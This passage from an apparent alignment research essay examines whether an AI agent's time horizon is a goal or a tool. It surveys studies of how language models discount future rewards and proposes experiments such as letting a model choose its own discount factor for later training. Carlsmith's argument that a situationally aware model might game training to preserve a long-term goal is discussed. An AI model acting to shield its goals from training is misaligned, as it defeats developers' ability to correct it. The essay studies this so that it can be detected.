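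Carlsmith thinks this sort of correction works best before a model has situational awareness, meaning it understands it is in training and how the training works. A model that already has a long-term goal and understands its training might turn down the trade and look short-sighted, because accepting it would lead developers to change the goal.

Carlsmith also considers whether training could extend the time horizon of a model's goal because a longer horizon improves performance. A model with a long-term goal might try hard to score well so that training leaves the goal intact. But gradient descent changes a network in tiny steps, and each step has to improve performance. Carlsmith compares this to slightly adjusting the connections in the brain of a man who mainly wants to spend time with his family, in order to make him devoted to the distant future. He doubts that small adjustments would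 change the man this way, but does not rule out the equivalent in a large network.

An agent could also have a goal with no time limit and treat the short horizon of its training as a nuisance, in which case the horizon is neither a goal nor a tool.

### Time preference in language models

Researchers have begun to measure how language models choose between smaller rewards soon and larger ones later. Since nearly all frameworks for training these models with reinforcement learning set γ to 1, any discounting in the results probably comes from somewhere else, such as human-written training text. The delays in these tests are also in days and years, whereas γ in training applies to tokens or turns.

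*Utility Engineering* (2025) found that the choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o fitted a hyperbolic curve closely and an exponential one less well, and that across models the hyperbolic fit improved with size. No single γ can produce a hyperbolic curve. But the main analysis left out models whose answers did not form a consistent curve, so it can't show how common stable discounting is. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most of the models lacked even the basic expected pattern, in which a later reward becomes more attractive as it grows and less attractive as the wait lengthens.

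Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2025), in *EconEvals*, found that more recently released models generally made more consistent choices between money now and money later. They asked each model to choose, on behalf of a user, between $100 now and a larger sum after one month, six months, one year or five years. They repeated each question 20 times, swapping the order of the options in half of the repetitions. To measure consistency, they calculated the annual interest rate that best fitted the model's answers and gave the model a reliability score based on how closely its choices followed that rate.

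The paper also reports that 36 variations of the prompt, which changed only the user's name, had little effect on the result. This shows that the models did not treat people differently by name, but it gives little evidence about how stable the preference is in other settings.

In another test, the prompt stated the interest rate that the user wanted the model to apply. The vast majority of recent models were good at discounting at the stated rate, as a system would be if the rate were only a tool. The main question also had the model decide on a user's behalf, so its default rate may be an estimate of what suits people rather than its own preference.

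Other prompts can shift the horizon too, but not in every model. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, estimated discount factors for 12 models and told them to be either future-oriented or present-oriented. The largest difference their questions could detect was 0.33, from 0.62 to 0.95. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3 mini, both reasoning models, shifted by nearly that much. Both also became more patient when told they were a finance minister, and less patient in an imagined disaster. Some other models, including GPT-4o, shifted in the opposite direction to the instruction. Grok-3 gave the same answer every time, and a small Llama model's answers were scattered. The stakes were about 20 cents, which may have given the models little to weigh.

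In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) studied the internals of Qwen3-4B, a small language model. On a standard questionnaire designed for people, the language models they tested discounted the future three to eight times less steeply than humans do. The models' discount rate, k, was below 0.005 per day, compared with about 0.013 for humans. At those rates, $100 in 100 days is worth at least $67 to the models and about $43 to a person.

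The model's preference did not carry over to a slightly different problem. The researchers offered it $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum in ten years, and set a deadline between one and five years away. Only the $20,000 would arrive in time, but the model chose the larger sum about half the time, mostly because of the order in which the options appeared. Of 29 other models, only leading ones such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and the Claude models chose correctly in at least 95% of cases. The smaller Claude models used a crude rule that failed at longer horizons.

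Several methods for finding which parts of the network affect these choices pointed to its middle and upper layers. Adding a suitable pattern of numbers to the activity in one of those layers multiplied the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one by 3.4, and adding the reverse pattern made short-term answers more likely. So this model contains something that influences how it chooses between sooner and later, and people can adjust it without retraining. That resembles a horizon in the policy itself, but neither this experiment nor any of the other studies tested whether the model would prefer to keep that setting.

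### What would tell the readings apart

To test whether the horizon is a goal or a tool for the trained agent, researchers have to change something that was fixed during training, because different values of γ can lead to the same behaviour on the training task.

Researchers could change the delays and prizes. For example, if an agent has learned when to wait for 10 points at γ = 0.9, they can raise the prize to 100. An agent that calculates with the discount should now wait up to 43 steps, while one that has memorised a cutoff should still wait no more than 21. This would distinguish impatience from habit, but it would not show whether staying impatient is one of the agent's goals.

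Researchers could change the length of episodes to distinguish a preference for early rewards from a belief about risk. An agent trained at γ = 1 in a world where each step has a 10% chance of ending the episode has the same incentive to hurry as an agent trained at γ = 0.9 in a safe world. If both have trained with several levels of risk and can see the current level, removing the risk should make the first agent wait for the ten points, while the second should still take the single point. Researchers could also run a simulator at half speed to see whether an agent's deadline depends on the number of steps or on clock time.

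The most direct test is to give the agent control of γ that it did not have during training. If it had the control while training at γ = 0.9, it would learn to leave γ alone whenever raising it would lower the return calculated at 0.9. It would learn this the same way it learns any other move, so its refusal would be no further evidence about its values. The agent also has to understand what the control does, which at present probably limits the test to planners and language models.

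The offer also has to specify whether the control changes the horizon over which the agent values rewards or the one over which it plans. An agent that cares about rewards over 100 steps might choose to plan over only 10 when it knows that its model of the world is poor. Jiang and colleagues made the same choice for their planners. An agent may therefore accept a shorter planning horizon while still valuing rewards over a long one, and it may refuse a longer planning horizon just because it expects to plan badly with it. A useful offer would change how the agent ranks outcomes without changing how well it predicts them. The researchers could then vary the number of points offered for accepting. In the earlier example, an agent that ranks outcomes with a discount factor of 0.9 should change its answer at about 0.58 points.

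For language models, researchers could adapt Højmark and colleagues' method, which *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* describes as applicable to dispositions other than reward-seeking. They could teach one copy of a model that its grader rewards finishing early while users want slow, thorough work, and teach another copy the reverse. The first copy should finish sooner if the model sets its pace to raise the grader's score, and the second should finish sooner if it sets its pace to serve users. If both finish equally early, the model may value speed in itself or may only be stopping early out of habit. To tell which, the researchers could let each copy choose the discount factor γ for its next round of training. A model with only a habit would have no particular reason to protect it, but a model that valued speed should choose a low γ in both copies, even if it believed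 this would reduce its reward.
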